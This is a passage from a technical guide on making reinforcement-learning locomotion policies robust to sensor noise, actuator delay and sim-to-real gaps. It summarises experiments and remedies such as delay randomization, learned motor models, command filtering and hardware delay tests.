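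Ahn and colleagues also trained policies with a smoothness penalty, the squared difference between the commands at successive states. They raised its weight steadily from zero during training so that the policy could learn to move before it had to move smoothly. The next table shows these policies' returns, averaged over ten training runs. A noise scale of 0.5 means uniformly distributed errors of up to half a reading's usual standard deviation.

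| Policy | No noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.5 | Share kept at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 | 1,852 | 1,343 | 51% |
| Hopper, PPO with penalty | 3,002 | 2,249 | 1,743 | 58% |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 | 1,777 | 1,114 | 42% |
| Hopper, SAC with penalty | 3,046 | 2,488 | 1,846 | 61% |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 | 2,851 | 1,652 | 47% |
| Walker, PPO with penalty | 4,071 | 3,384 | 2,427 | 60% |
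| Walker, SAC | 4,189 | 3,726 | 2,902 | 69% |
| Walker, SAC with penalty | 4,714 | 4,531 | 3,583 | 76% |

The smoother policies kept a larger share of their returns in all four comparisons, which suggests that excessive sensitivity caused part of the loss. They still lost 24% to 42%, so sensitivity probably wasn't the only cause. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, often several hundred points on either side.

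A penalty on changes in the command over time also reduces sensitivity to noise. When several states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls their commands towards the next state's command, and therefore towards each other. The mean squared difference between two randomly chosen commands from these states is twice their variance, and the variance can't exceed their mean squared distance from the next command. On average, the squared difference is therefore at most twice the penalty. If neighbouring states often lead to the same next states, the policy becomes less sensitive to small errors.

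Reducing sensitivity in every direction can reduce performance more. LipsNet++, which does this, kept 90% of its return on the walker with PPO at the highest noise level, but its clean return was only 2,344, so the high percentage does not mean the policy performed well. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) describes the same trade-off between smoothness and the range of behaviour a policy can express.

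The slopes describe only the policy, not the loop that it forms with the body. To study the whole loop, Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran pairs of simulations that started almost identically. They estimated the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the difference grows:

λ = (1/t) · ln(difference after t steps / difference at the start)

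If a difference of 0.0001 between two runs grows to 0.01 in 50 steps, the exponent λ is ln(100)/50, or about 0.09 per step. A negative λ means the two runs converge. Policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but positive ones on the walker and cheetah tasks. In one example, tilting the walker's torso by an extra 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different movement after 50 steps.

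A policy with a positive exponent doesn't necessarily fall. Two walkers half a stride apart have very different joint angles, but both may be walking well. These policies earned high average returns, though Young and Pugeault found starting positions where a tiny change greatly reduced the return. The exponent is therefore most useful alongside the fall rate, as a warning that a few good episodes may not be representative.

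### Commands that jump between the limits

A log of the commands shows how fast they change and how often they reach the motor's limits. The tester needs logs from both a clean run and the faulty one, because a fault can itself cause oscillation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists observation noise, unfamiliar states and differences between simulated and real physics as causes of rapid oscillation. If delay and high gains cause the oscillation, its frequency usually falls as the tester adds delay.

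Many learned policies switch between the upper and lower command limits even without a fault. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can be optimal. Suppose a command *a* between −1 and 1 adds *b · a* to the future reward, where *b* depends on the current state. The best command then depends on the task's penalty for using it.

| Cost of the command | Best command |
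|---|---|
| None | 1 if b is positive, −1 if b is negative |
| Its size, \|a\| | 1 or −1 if b is beyond ±1, otherwise 0 |
| Its square, a² | b/2, up to the limits |

With no control penalty, full power in one direction or the other is always at least as good as half power. A small penalty hardly changes this. The penalty for Gymnasium's walker is only 0.001 · a², so the best command in this simplified model would be 500 · b, which is beyond the limits unless b is tiny.

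Seyde and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the usual policies with ones that could choose only the two extreme commands. Across four learning algorithms and a range of simulated tasks, these policies generally did about as well as the usual ones. The usual policies also used extreme commands much of the time, especially on the walker and the quadruped. On the cart-pole, they used full power to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it upright.

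Seyde and colleagues then tested the finished policies with noise, delay, dropped and stuck readings, and a lower control frequency. The policies restricted to extreme commands lost about as much performance as the normal ones. They suggest that the body's inertia smooths out the jumps between commands. But the normal policies were already switching heavily, so this was hardly a comparison with smooth control. Training with penalties on large or rapidly changing commands gave a better comparison. The penalties reduced the switching, but robustness improved only slightly, and the quadruped's ordinary return fell.

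Frequent switching can also come from the learning algorithm. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, and 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. When 14 motors drove the same skeleton instead, about 9.5% of commands were near a limit, by a slightly stricter threshold. They suspected that the muscles' slow response was the cause, but removing it from the simulation changed little.

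Commands ended up near their limits partly because of an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy during training for choosing varied commands. PPO draws each command from an unlimited range and then squeezes it into the allowed one. The usual bonus measures variety before the squeeze, so it encourages wider and wider draws even when most of them end up at a limit. In a matched comparison, 71% of commands were near a limit with this bonus, 30% with no bonus and 19% with a bonus computed after the squeeze. The reward for walking was the same in all three.

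*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an even larger difference. In a maze task for a simulated humanoid, commands exceeded 95% of the limit 0.7% of the time with one learning method and 92.3% of the time with another. A high rate of extreme commands is a reason to check what the real motors can do, but it doesn't show that the task required such commands or that the policy will fail under delay.

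### Flight time and landings

A robot whose body rotates at 1 radian per second turns 5.7 degrees during a 0.1-second flight, whatever the policy commands. The tester can measure flight time as the share of control steps in which no foot touches the ground.

Impact forces are also relevant, but a high force is partly a result of the time the robot spends in the air. The average upward force over a whole stride has to equal the robot's weight, so a robot that is in the air a quarter of the time needs an average of 1/0.75 = 1.33 times its weight while it is on the ground. Short, sharp peaks above that average are a better sign that a landing has to be well timed.

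These measurements show that timing could matter, as Kordos and colleagues argued for their bounding quadruped, but not that it caused a particular fall. The tester can check this directly by delaying the commands only from 40 ms before each landing to 40 ms after it, then repeating the test with a delay of the same length in the middle of the stance. The tester can also raise parts of the ground by 2 cm while keeping every signal exact and on time. A foot that descends at 1 metre per second then lands 20 ms early. If these bumps make the robot fall, the policy probably depends on exact contact timing.

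### Replays and pushes

Replaying a successful episode shows how much a policy needs feedback. The tester records the commands from the episode and sends them to the body again without using any sensor readings. The replay has to begin from a slightly different state or include a small disturbance, because in a deterministic simulator, a replay from the same state reproduces the original episode whether or not the policy needs feedback.

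*Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a physical version of this test. The policy used a camera to steer a droplet around an L-shaped path in 404 steps, or 20.2 seconds. When the researchers replayed the motor commands without the camera, the droplet stayed close to the original path on the first straight section and then stopped at the corner. The point where a replay fails can therefore show which part of a task requires feedback.

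A successful replay is harder to interpret. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), a policy controlled the drag of a flow in a physical experiment. The researchers replayed each recorded sequence of actions five times and got about the same average performance as with live readings. They note that this doesn't show feedback is useless, because they had carefully matched and stabilised the conditions.

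The benefit of feedback also depends on the terrain. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, feedback made a real soft-legged quadruped 17% faster on flat ground and 56% faster on a slope. A replay on flat ground alone would have understated the importance of the sensors.

A gait that ignores its sensors, like the sine waves of Raffin and colleagues, passes any sensor noise test but can't react to a push, so testers need a push test as well as a noise test. If a policy keeps its score under noise but falls after a light push, it may hardly be using its sensor readings. If it recovers, the tester should apply the same push while replaying its recorded actions, since a wide stance or springy legs can steady a body without feedback.

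The pushes need to come from every side. In *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pulled a real quadruped sideways with a rope. The robot adjusted its steps and stayed up when pulled to the left but fell when pulled to the right, although its body was symmetrical. A policy from a different training run was weaker on its left side. The researchers attribute these differences to unbalanced experience in training. A tester who pushed from only one side could have judged either policy robust or fragile, depending on the side.

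### Noise and the reality gap

Researchers studied dependence on simulated precision long before today's learning algorithms. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with sensors for light and nearby objects. They measured how its motors and sensors behaved and built a simulation from the results. They then used artificial evolution, repeatedly copying and mutating the most successful controllers, to produce small neural networks for avoiding obstacles and for driving to a lamp.

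The researchers ran evolution with no noise, with noise at the level they had measured, and with twice that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, which gave 30 networks to try on the robot. They scored each network out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The table gives the averages.

| Noise during evolution | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match | Lamp: behaviour | Lamp: match |
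|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level gave the best average in every column. For the two tasks together, the match score was 7.9 with measured noise and 5.9 with none, a difference about three times its standard error. However, the scores were subjective, and the Khepera robot is unusually easy to simulate accurately.

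One network evolved without noise depended on precise turns. In simulation, it earned a high score by steering the robot around the arena with turns of exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off its route. The network did not use the sensors on one side, and the robot hit obstacles there.

Too much noise in simulation instead produced a network that depended on the noise. This lamp-seeking network had two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive their wheels. In the simulation with double noise, random errors sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors had less noise, so the robot jittered from side to side and approached the lamp very slowly. The network scored 7 for its behaviour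 in simulation and 2 for the match between simulation and reality.

A tester can check whether a policy depends on noise by reducing the noise. If a policy trained with noise does worse when the noise is halved or switched off, it may be using the noise to move.

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) concluded that adding noise isn't enough, because a controller can rely on noise that is always present. He divided a simulation into the features that have a basis in reality and the arbitrary details that programmers add to complete it. The arbitrary details should change randomly from one trial to the next, so that no controller can succeed reliably by using them. If the designer knows only that a sensor returns something between 0 and 13, the simulation could return a steady 7 in one trial, a steady 2 in the next and scattered values in a third.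 The realistic features should also vary between trials, but only by about as much as the simulation might be wrong about them.

Jakobi tested this on a Khepera robot that had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at a junction. The simulation had only about 300 lines of code and modelled the corridor walls but not the junction. At the junction, it gave the sensors arbitrary values that changed between trials. Controllers that succeeded reliably in simulation also worked very robustly on the real robot. With too much variation, however, no successful controller evolves.

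### Did the policy exploit the simulator?

When a policy with a high return fails under a small delay, some engineers say that it exploited the simulator. They mean that its return depended on precision that no robot has, and so overstates how well it can walk. Seyde and colleagues write that pure return maximisation "may exploit both simulation and task peculiarities".

Ordinary training does not discourage a policy from depending on exact readings or immediate actions, because the optimizer compares policies only by their returns in the simulator. If two gaits earn the same return there, the optimizer does not favor the one that would survive a delay. If exact readings make a slightly faster gait possible, it will select that gait even though it is more fragile.

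The opposing view is that the policy solved the task it was given and the engineer specified the wrong task. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) contains a simple example that supports this view, in which a frictionless cart has to stop at a target as soon as possible and loses a point for each step. The best solution is full thrust towards the target, then full thrust in reverse. If the cart starts at rest one unit away and full thrust accelerates it by one unit per second squared, it should switch after exactly one second. Switching 0.1 seconds late carries it 0.21 units past the target, and the task allows an error of only 0.1. The best policy for this task is therefore fragile, even though it uses no trick or flaw in the physics. An engineer who wants a cart that tolerates late commands has to include them in the simulation.

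Both views assume that the fragile behaviour earned extra reward. The tester can check this by comparing the fragile policy with a robust one in tests without faults. If the robust policy scores as well, the dependence earned no extra reward. The smoothed policies of Ahn and colleagues had higher average returns in such tests than the ordinary ones on the hopper and the walker. The quadruped that resisted pulls from only one side also gained nothing from its weakness. These weaknesses seem to be accidents of learning, so neither "exploitation" nor "solving the stated task" describes them well.

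In other cases, fragile behavior did come with a higher score. The bounding quadruped of Kordos and colleagues had a fragile gait but climbed harder terrain than the trotting one. The lamp-seeking network earned its score from noise that the real robot didn't have.

Kordos and colleagues themselves write that a different policy, which they trained without limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities, "learns to exploit the simulator". It broke one of these limits in 53% of control steps and the others less often. But its velocity error was 0.35 m/s, compared with 0.19 m/s for the policy trained with limits, and it used over five times as much energy per metre on flat ground. The simulator allowed this violent gait, but the gentler one would apparently have earned more reward, because the reward depended on tracking the target velocity and saving energy.

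What the engineer should change depends on whether the behavior that makes the policy fragile also increases its reward. If it does, a better optimizer will probably make the policy more fragile, so the engineer has to change the simulator or the reward. If it doesn't, a smoothness penalty or a different learning algorithm may remove the fragility without lowering the policy's score in undisturbed tests.

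## Hardening a policy and checking it on a robot

An engineer who knows why a policy failed can start with the easiest remedy, training with the robot's actual delay. Other remedies require motor data or more training time, or reduce performance. Some also create new problems, so it's best to add them one at a time and repeat the tests after each.

### Training with the measured delay

Simulating delay requires only a buffer like the one in the test wrapper, set to the robot's measured latency, though the policy usually also needs an action history. In *REX*, van der Heijden, Kober and colleagues (2025) used a small drone to compare policies trained with and without simulated delay. The drone had to fly around a circle as fast as possible without leaving the line, and its commands took about 34 ms to affect its flight.

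| Radius of the circle | Delay in training | Simulated speed | Real speed | Simulated distance from path | Real distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | No | 2.23 m/s | 2.05 m/s | 0.02 m | 0.21 m |
| 1.00 m | Yes | 1.95 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.06 m |
| 0.75 m | No | 1.92 m/s | 1.63 m/s | 0.02 m | 0.19 m |
| 0.75 m | Yes | 1.67 m/s | 1.64 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.50 m | No | 1.61 m/s | 1.18 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.24 m |
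| 0.50 m | Yes | 1.39 m/s | 1.36 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |

The policies trained without delay flew about 15% faster in simulation. On the real drone they lost that lead, swung from side to side and strayed 3.5 to 6 times as far from the path as the others. The harm was greatest on the smallest circle, where the drone has to turn most sharply.

In Tan and colleagues' transfer trial, only the controllers trained with both realistic latency and a better motor model did well on the Minitaur robot. For each simulator setup, the researchers trained 100 controllers with different random seeds and settings, then ran the three with the highest simulated returns three times each on the robot. Choosing by simulated return probably widened the gap between simulated and real performance for the plain simulator, because it favours controllers that do well only in that simulator.

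The motor model also affected which gait the robot learned. Bullet's built-in position control calculates whatever torque will satisfy its equation at the end of each step, so it stays stable with gains that would make a real motor oscillate. Tan and colleagues suspect that it also damps the joints too much. In the plain simulator, the robot learned only a slow walk. With a better motor model and simulated latency, it learned to gallop, at 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. Latency makes control harder, so the faster gait probably came from the motor model, while both changes helped the policy work on the robot.

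### Randomizing delay and noise

A policy trained with one fixed delay can become too specialised to that delay, but real latency fluctuates. Tan and colleagues therefore drew a new latency between 0 and 40 ms for each training episode, along with random values for sensor noise, sensor bias, mass, friction and other properties. Some training also included pushes of 130 to 220 newtons.

Tan and colleagues tested the finished controllers at ten values of each property. The controllers trained with randomization had a lower average return, but their returns varied less from one setting to another. On the robot, randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real returns. The best group combined randomization with inputs limited to the body's tilt and rotation. In all nine of its runs, the robot covered more than three metres and stayed up for the whole episode of about six seconds. Because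 the paper reports the combined effect of random physical properties and pushes, this result doesn't show how much the random latency contributed.

Evidence about delay alone comes from a robot arm that pushed objects across a table. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, Sandha, Garcia and colleagues report that the arm's success rate on hardware was 89% after training with random delays and 29% after training without them. The policies had memory, which may have let them infer the delay from recent events.

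A robot with a camera needs separate random delays for vision and for its body sensors. In *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization*, Imai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the timing on a Unitree A1, a quadruped with a depth camera on its head. Joint readings arrived every 2.5 ms and depth images about every 33 ms. Running the network took 4 ms with body readings alone and 40 ms with images as well.

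In training, they drew a delay of 0 to 40 ms for the body readings in each episode and interpolated between stored readings. For vision, the simulator kept the last 16 images, one per 40 ms control step, and divided them into four groups by age. The policy received one random image from each group, so the newest image it received could be up to 120 ms old. Interpolating between images worked less well, possibly in part because a mixture of two depth images can show a surface at a distance where neither image has one.

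On the real robot, the policy trained this way went 1.9 times as far as a policy trained without delay, both among widely spaced boxes and with a moving box. It went about 1.4 times as far in a forest and among densely placed boxes. Both policies had almost the same number of collisions per run. In a simulation with moving obstacles, training with fixed instead of random delays reduced the distance travelled only slightly, but increased the time in contact with obstacles from 84 to 546 time steps. None of these comparisons included a policy trained with one random delay shared by all sensors, so the benefit of separate delays is plausible but untested.

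### Learning how the motors respond

On some robots, no fixed delay describes the motors well enough. Each joint of the ANYmal quadruped has a spring between the motor and the leg, and the joint's response time depends on the size of the movement. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the same way with three motor models and tested the policies on the robot.

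The ideal model produced any commanded torque instantly. The analytical model contained the real motor controller's code, physical parameters from experiments and design files, and several sources of delay. Hwangbo and colleagues adjusted its latency, damping and friction by hand for more than a week. With either model, the real robot couldn't take a single step without falling. Its limbs shook violently, which they attribute to delays that the models didn't represent properly.

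The third model was a small neural network trained on data from the robot's own joints. It predicted a joint's torque from the joint's velocity and the difference between its target and actual position, using the current values and those from 10 and 20 ms earlier. The older values let it reproduce delays and the spring's slow response. To collect the data, the researchers moved the feet in waves of 5 to 10 cm at 1 to 25 Hz and disturbed the robot by hand. Recording all 12 joints at 400 Hz gave them over a million samples in less than four minutes.

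On recordings of the trained policies walking, the network's typical torque error was 0.97 N·m, compared with 5.74 N·m for the ideal model, on motors with a limit of 40 N·m. The policy trained with this network walked for five minutes without a failure, and a faster policy reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above the robot's previous record. The policies still worked after more than three months of wear and hardware changes, including a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

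The training procedure was identical for all three models, so the motor model caused the difference. But the network captured delay, slow response and friction together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The method also needs torque measurements, which the Mini Pupper's cheap servos don't provide. In simulation, the network used about half of the computing time.

A learned motor model can be wrong in situations that are missing from its data. During training, a simulated robot falls and hits the ground in ways that nobody would try on an expensive machine. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, therefore used a formula with only four coefficients for a hydraulic robot of more than 300 kg. It has the form

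next torque = a · (target − position) + (1 − b) · present torque − c · velocity + impact correction

The second term carries part of the present torque into the next step, so the simulated joint responds gradually, as the real one does. The correction applies when an impact forces the joint to move against its own torque. Twenty seconds of walking data were enough to fit the coefficients. The robot then walked at 1 m/s using a policy trained on this model. A short formula can't represent every effect, but it is less likely than a neural network to give absurd torques in an unfamiliar fall.

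### Giving the policy the delay as an input

A policy trained with random delays has to use the same behaviour for all of them if its inputs don't reveal the current delay. Suppose driving fast earns 10 points when commands are delayed by 20 ms and 2 points when they are delayed by 100 ms, while driving slowly earns 7 points in both cases. If the two delays are equally common, driving fast averages 6 points, so the policy learns to drive slowly all the time. A policy that receives the delay as an input can drive fast at 20 ms and slowly at 100 ms, for an average of 8.5 points.

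Sandha and colleagues tested this idea on a 1/18-scale model car that steers by camera. They trained two kinds of policy with computing delays of 10 to 120 ms. One received only the camera images, while the other also received the time the network took to run and the time between images, both of which a robot can measure while it drives. The table gives the number of successful laps on a real track, out of 24 attempts.

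| Computing delay | Random delays only | Random delays and timing input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 | 20 |
| 60 ms | 11 | 17 |
| 100 ms | 7 | 13 |

Performance still depended on the delay after training with random delays, even though all three delays lay within the training range. At 1.45 m/s with a 100 ms delay, the car travels 14.5 cm, more than a quarter of the track's width, before a steering command takes effect. On the simulated track, the policies with timing input slowed from 1.50 to 1.40 m/s as the delay rose from 20 to 100 ms, mostly in the curves. The other policies kept roughly the same speed.

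A difference of six laps at a single delay could easily be chance. Over the two longer delays together, policies with the timing input completed 30 of 48 laps, and those without it completed 18 of 48. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if every attempt were independent, but the attempts came from only three trained networks of each kind, so the evidence is weaker than that. Policies with the timing input still failed in nearly half of their attempts at 100 ms.

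Memory partly substitutes for timing input. On the simulated half-cheetah, the best average training reward was 857 with random delays only, 974 with memory added, 1,199 with timing input added instead, and 1,278 with both. The networks with memory needed about four times as many training iterations.

### Predicting where the body will be

An engineer can also keep the old policy and have a program on the robot predict the body's state from the late readings and the pending commands. The program has to predict the state at the moment when the next command will take effect.

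Part of the delay is hidden, because a computer can log when an image arrives but not how long the camera took to produce it. For a motor-driven pendulum, van der Heijden and colleagues recorded 21 seconds of motor commands and images, then replayed the commands in a simulator. A search program adjusted 27 numbers until the simulated pendulum matched the images. Two of these numbers were the hidden delays, about 7 ms for the motor and 8 ms for the camera. With computing and communication, the total delay was around 50 ms.

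The forward prediction reduced the typical error in the pendulum's angle from 15° to about 6°. With it, a policy trained on exact states and without any delay consistently swung the real pendulum up. The policy did worse with the estimated state but no forward prediction. It also did worse with readings from an angle sensor that has almost no delay, because those readings do not account for the time before a command takes effect.

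This method requires an accurate model that runs in real time. Such a model is easier to build for a pendulum than for a walking robot, whose movement changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. The method also assumes that the hidden delays are constant.

### Smoothing the commands

If a policy shakes because it responds too strongly to small errors, a smoothness penalty in training can reduce its gains without adding any delay. A filter on the robot is quicker to install because it requires no training, but it makes every command late. The simplest filter mixes each new command with the previous output:

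output = (1 − λ) · previous output + λ · new command

A smaller λ smooths more. The filter delays slow movements by an average of (1 − λ)/λ updates, because older commands still make up part of its output. If random noise in the commands is independent between updates, the filter multiplies the noise's standard deviation by √(λ/(2 − λ)).

| λ | Noise left in the commands | Delay with updates every 4 ms | Delay with updates every 20 ms |
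|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 1 ms | 5 ms |
| 0.5 | 58% | 4 ms | 20 ms |
| 0.2 | 33% | 16 ms | 80 ms |
| 0.1 | 23% | 36 ms | 180 ms |

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) used λ = 0.2 on the Laikago, another Unitree quadruped, with updates every 4 ms. They call this a weak filter with a cutoff of 62.5 Hz, but these numbers give a cutoff closer to 10 Hz, and 62.5 seems to be that frequency in radians per second. The filter therefore delays slow movements by 16 ms.

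The filter's 16 ms delay caused little trouble on the robot, perhaps because the policy also issued commands more often there, which offset 11 ms of the delay. In training, the policy issued a command every 26 ms, so the command in use was 13 ms old on average. On the robot, it issued one every 4 ms, which reduced the average age to 2 ms. An engineer who adds the same filter without speeding up the policy gets the full 16 ms delay.

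The simulation should therefore include the filter during both training and testing. Otherwise, the policy is not exposed to the filter's delay until it runs on the robot. Lowering the control rate also smooths movement and helped ANYmal policies tolerate delay, but at very low rates the policies recovered poorly from disturbances.

### Network design under a 76 ms delay

Weddington and colleagues compared four kinds of network on the Mini Pupper, whose delay lasts almost four control steps at 50 Hz. They trained all four with the same reward and simulated delay. A feedforward network has no memory. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network carries information from step to step in an internal store, a GRU (gated recurrent unit) does so with a simpler mechanism, and a transformer learns which past readings to use.

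Only the LSTM learned a stable gait directly. The feedforward network first had to train with shorter delays, weaker penalties and smaller movements, all of which the researchers increased in stages. It then matched the LSTM's reward in simulation. The GRU and the transformer did not learn to walk well within the training budget.

The researchers suggest that the LSTM's memory cell is well suited to holding commands until they take effect. But the networks received only the most recent command as input, although three or four were usually pending. A feedforward network given the full action history might have learned without the gradual training. It is also hard to generalise from the GRU's failure, since a GRU helped Sandha and colleagues' half-cheetah.

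On the robot, both the feedforward policy and the LSTM received estimated joint readings instead of real ones. The feedforward policy's readings came from a simple motor simulation with at least six parameters that the researchers had to tune by hand. For the LSTM, they trained a small network for each servo to predict its position from the commands. These networks needed only 390 samples per joint and reduced the prediction error from 0.1–1.8 radians to 0.003–0.03 radians. Only six of the LSTM's 60 inputs came from real sensors, which measured body rotation and tilt.

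With this set-up, the robot walked forwards, backwards and sideways and turned on command, although it drifted slightly clockwise. Its legs moved at 2.8 Hz, about half the 5.3 Hz of the earlier replay test, and the policy ran at 25 Hz on the robot instead of 50 Hz, so the rhythm seems to depend on the number of policy steps rather than on elapsed time. The commands passed through an 8 Hz filter, which adds at least 20 ms of delay to slow movements. The test shows that a learned rhythm can drive this robot without joint feedback, but not that a policy can use joint feedback that arrives 76 ms late.

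### When hardening goes too far

A training range that is much wider than the robot's real variation can make a policy slow. Of the two pendulum controllers at 50 Hz, the high-gain one recovers over five times faster but tolerates only 23 ms of added delay. If training delays range from 0 to 20 ms, both controllers survive every episode and the fast one gets more reward. If they range from 0 to 40 ms, the fast one fails in over 40% of episodes, so training favours the slow one. If the real robot's delay is always 15 ms, the wider range makes the robot recover more slowly for no benefit.

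Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues saw such caution in a quadruped robot. They used the wide randomization ranges from an earlier project, whose policies had an extra module that adapted them to current conditions. Without that module, their policy became conservative. This fits the calculation for the car, in which wide variation reduces performance less when the policy can tell what conditions it faces.

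Xie and colleagues trained trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago robot without randomization, and these worked directly on the real robot. Earlier researchers had failed to transfer similar gaits to the same model of robot without further adaptation on hardware. They had used motor controllers with a stiffness of 220, while Xie and colleagues used 40, and the earlier policies had not received the body's velocity as an input.

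Xie and colleagues tested whether these choices mattered by training trotting policies with a stiffness of 160 and pacing policies without body velocity, each with and without randomization. The randomization included latencies of 0 to 20 ms. They conclude that randomization alone could not make up for such choices, and that randomizing properties that cause no problem can make a policy conservative while adding little robustness. They recommend using simulation to find which properties cause failures and randomizing only those. But their robot's own latency was usually below 4 ms, so their success without simulated delay is weak evidence about a robot like the Mini Pupper.

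Widening the ranges also doesn't help if the simulator has no setting for the error that matters. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* describes an alternative for a 100 kg humanoid. In each training episode, a small network with random weights adds joint torques that depend on the robot's current state. These torques can imitate complicated friction or soft ground, which the usual settings leave out. The researchers still simulate latency separately, with a buffer of past commands.

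Too much realism can also stop a policy from learning. At the start of training, a policy's commands are nearly random. If a long delay makes the robot fall almost at once whatever the commands, better and worse attempts get nearly the same reward. This may be why the Mini Pupper's feedforward network needed to start with shorter delays.

In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with motor strength in large humanoids. Making a robot c times as large in every direction multiplies its mass by c³ and its limb length by c. The joint stiffness needed to hold it up therefore grows by a factor of c⁴, but the maximum torque of its motors grows by only c³. In a robot twice as large, the same random change in a joint's target uses twice the share of the available torque. Many attempts then hit the torque limit, which makes exploration less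 useful.

One position paper proposes training the first policy in an easy simulator with soft joints and no latency, joint friction or torque limits. A second network learns to predict the robot's next pose. The final policy then trains in a realistic simulator, with a reward for following the predicted poses. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo walked using a policy trained this way. The paper reports only this case and does not compare the method with direct training, so it shows that the method can work but not that it was necessary.

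### Repeating the tests

A hardened policy needs a new fixed-policy test with delays that were not used in training. If training covered every delay from 0 to 40 ms, a test at 30 ms is not new. The engineer can leave a gap in the training range, for example from 20 to 25 ms, and test inside the gap as well as at 50 and 60 ms. If the results lead to more training, the next test needs new delays, because the engineer used the old ones to choose the policy.

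The test should also use delay patterns that were not used in training, because a policy trained only with a roughly constant delay within each episode may react badly when the delay changes partway through. Sandha and colleagues tested their half-cheetah and ant policies with delays that varied at every step. In one test, the delay also increased after one third and two thirds of the episode, which imitates a computer gradually taking on more work.

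The engineer should next test the hardened policy in the clean simulator, from the same starting states as the original policy. The results should list speed, energy use and falls separately, because a policy may fall less often just by moving more slowly. It also helps to test both policies at the robot's measured delay. If the hardened policy is 10% slower in the clean simulator but keeps walking at the measured delay, the loss is probably worth it. If the original policy already walked well at that delay, the engineer may have given up speed for robustness that the robot doesn't need.

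The last test is on the robot, with a safety rope to catch it. The engineer puts a buffer between the policy and the motor controller and increases the added delay from zero, a few milliseconds at a time, until the robot falls. The simulated robot goes through the same procedure. Xie and colleagues did this with several kinds of disturbance, and counted a run as successful if the robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds. The simulated results are averages over three policies per gait, while the real robot ran one of them.

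| Limit before failure | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest added delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Heaviest extra load | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest motor stiffness (training value: 40) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Steepest climb | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Steepest descent | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulated and real delay limits agree closely, but the pacing robot could carry less than half the load predicted in simulation, and both gaits failed on much gentler climbs than predicted. A simulator that is accurate about delay can therefore be wrong about other conditions, so each kind of fault needs its own comparison between simulation and robot.

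Comparisons of delay limits have to include the robot's own latency. If the Laikago's latency was 4 ms, it failed at a total delay of 20 ms when 16 ms was added. If a simulation with no latency predicts failure at 60 ms, but a robot with a measured latency of 20 ms fails when the engineer adds 15 ms, the robot's total is 35 ms. Up to 25 ms of delay may then be missing from the simulation, perhaps from a filter or a slow motor. Other errors, such as motors that are weaker than in the simulation, could also lower the limit. The engineer can check for such errors by repeating the motor measurements before changing the policy again.

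Finding the longest delay the robot can tolerate takes more than one run at each delay. Even if the robot stays up in ten out of ten runs, its true failure rate at that delay could be as high as 26%. Shuffling the order of the delays also helps, because otherwise the longest delays come last, when the motors are hot and the battery is low.
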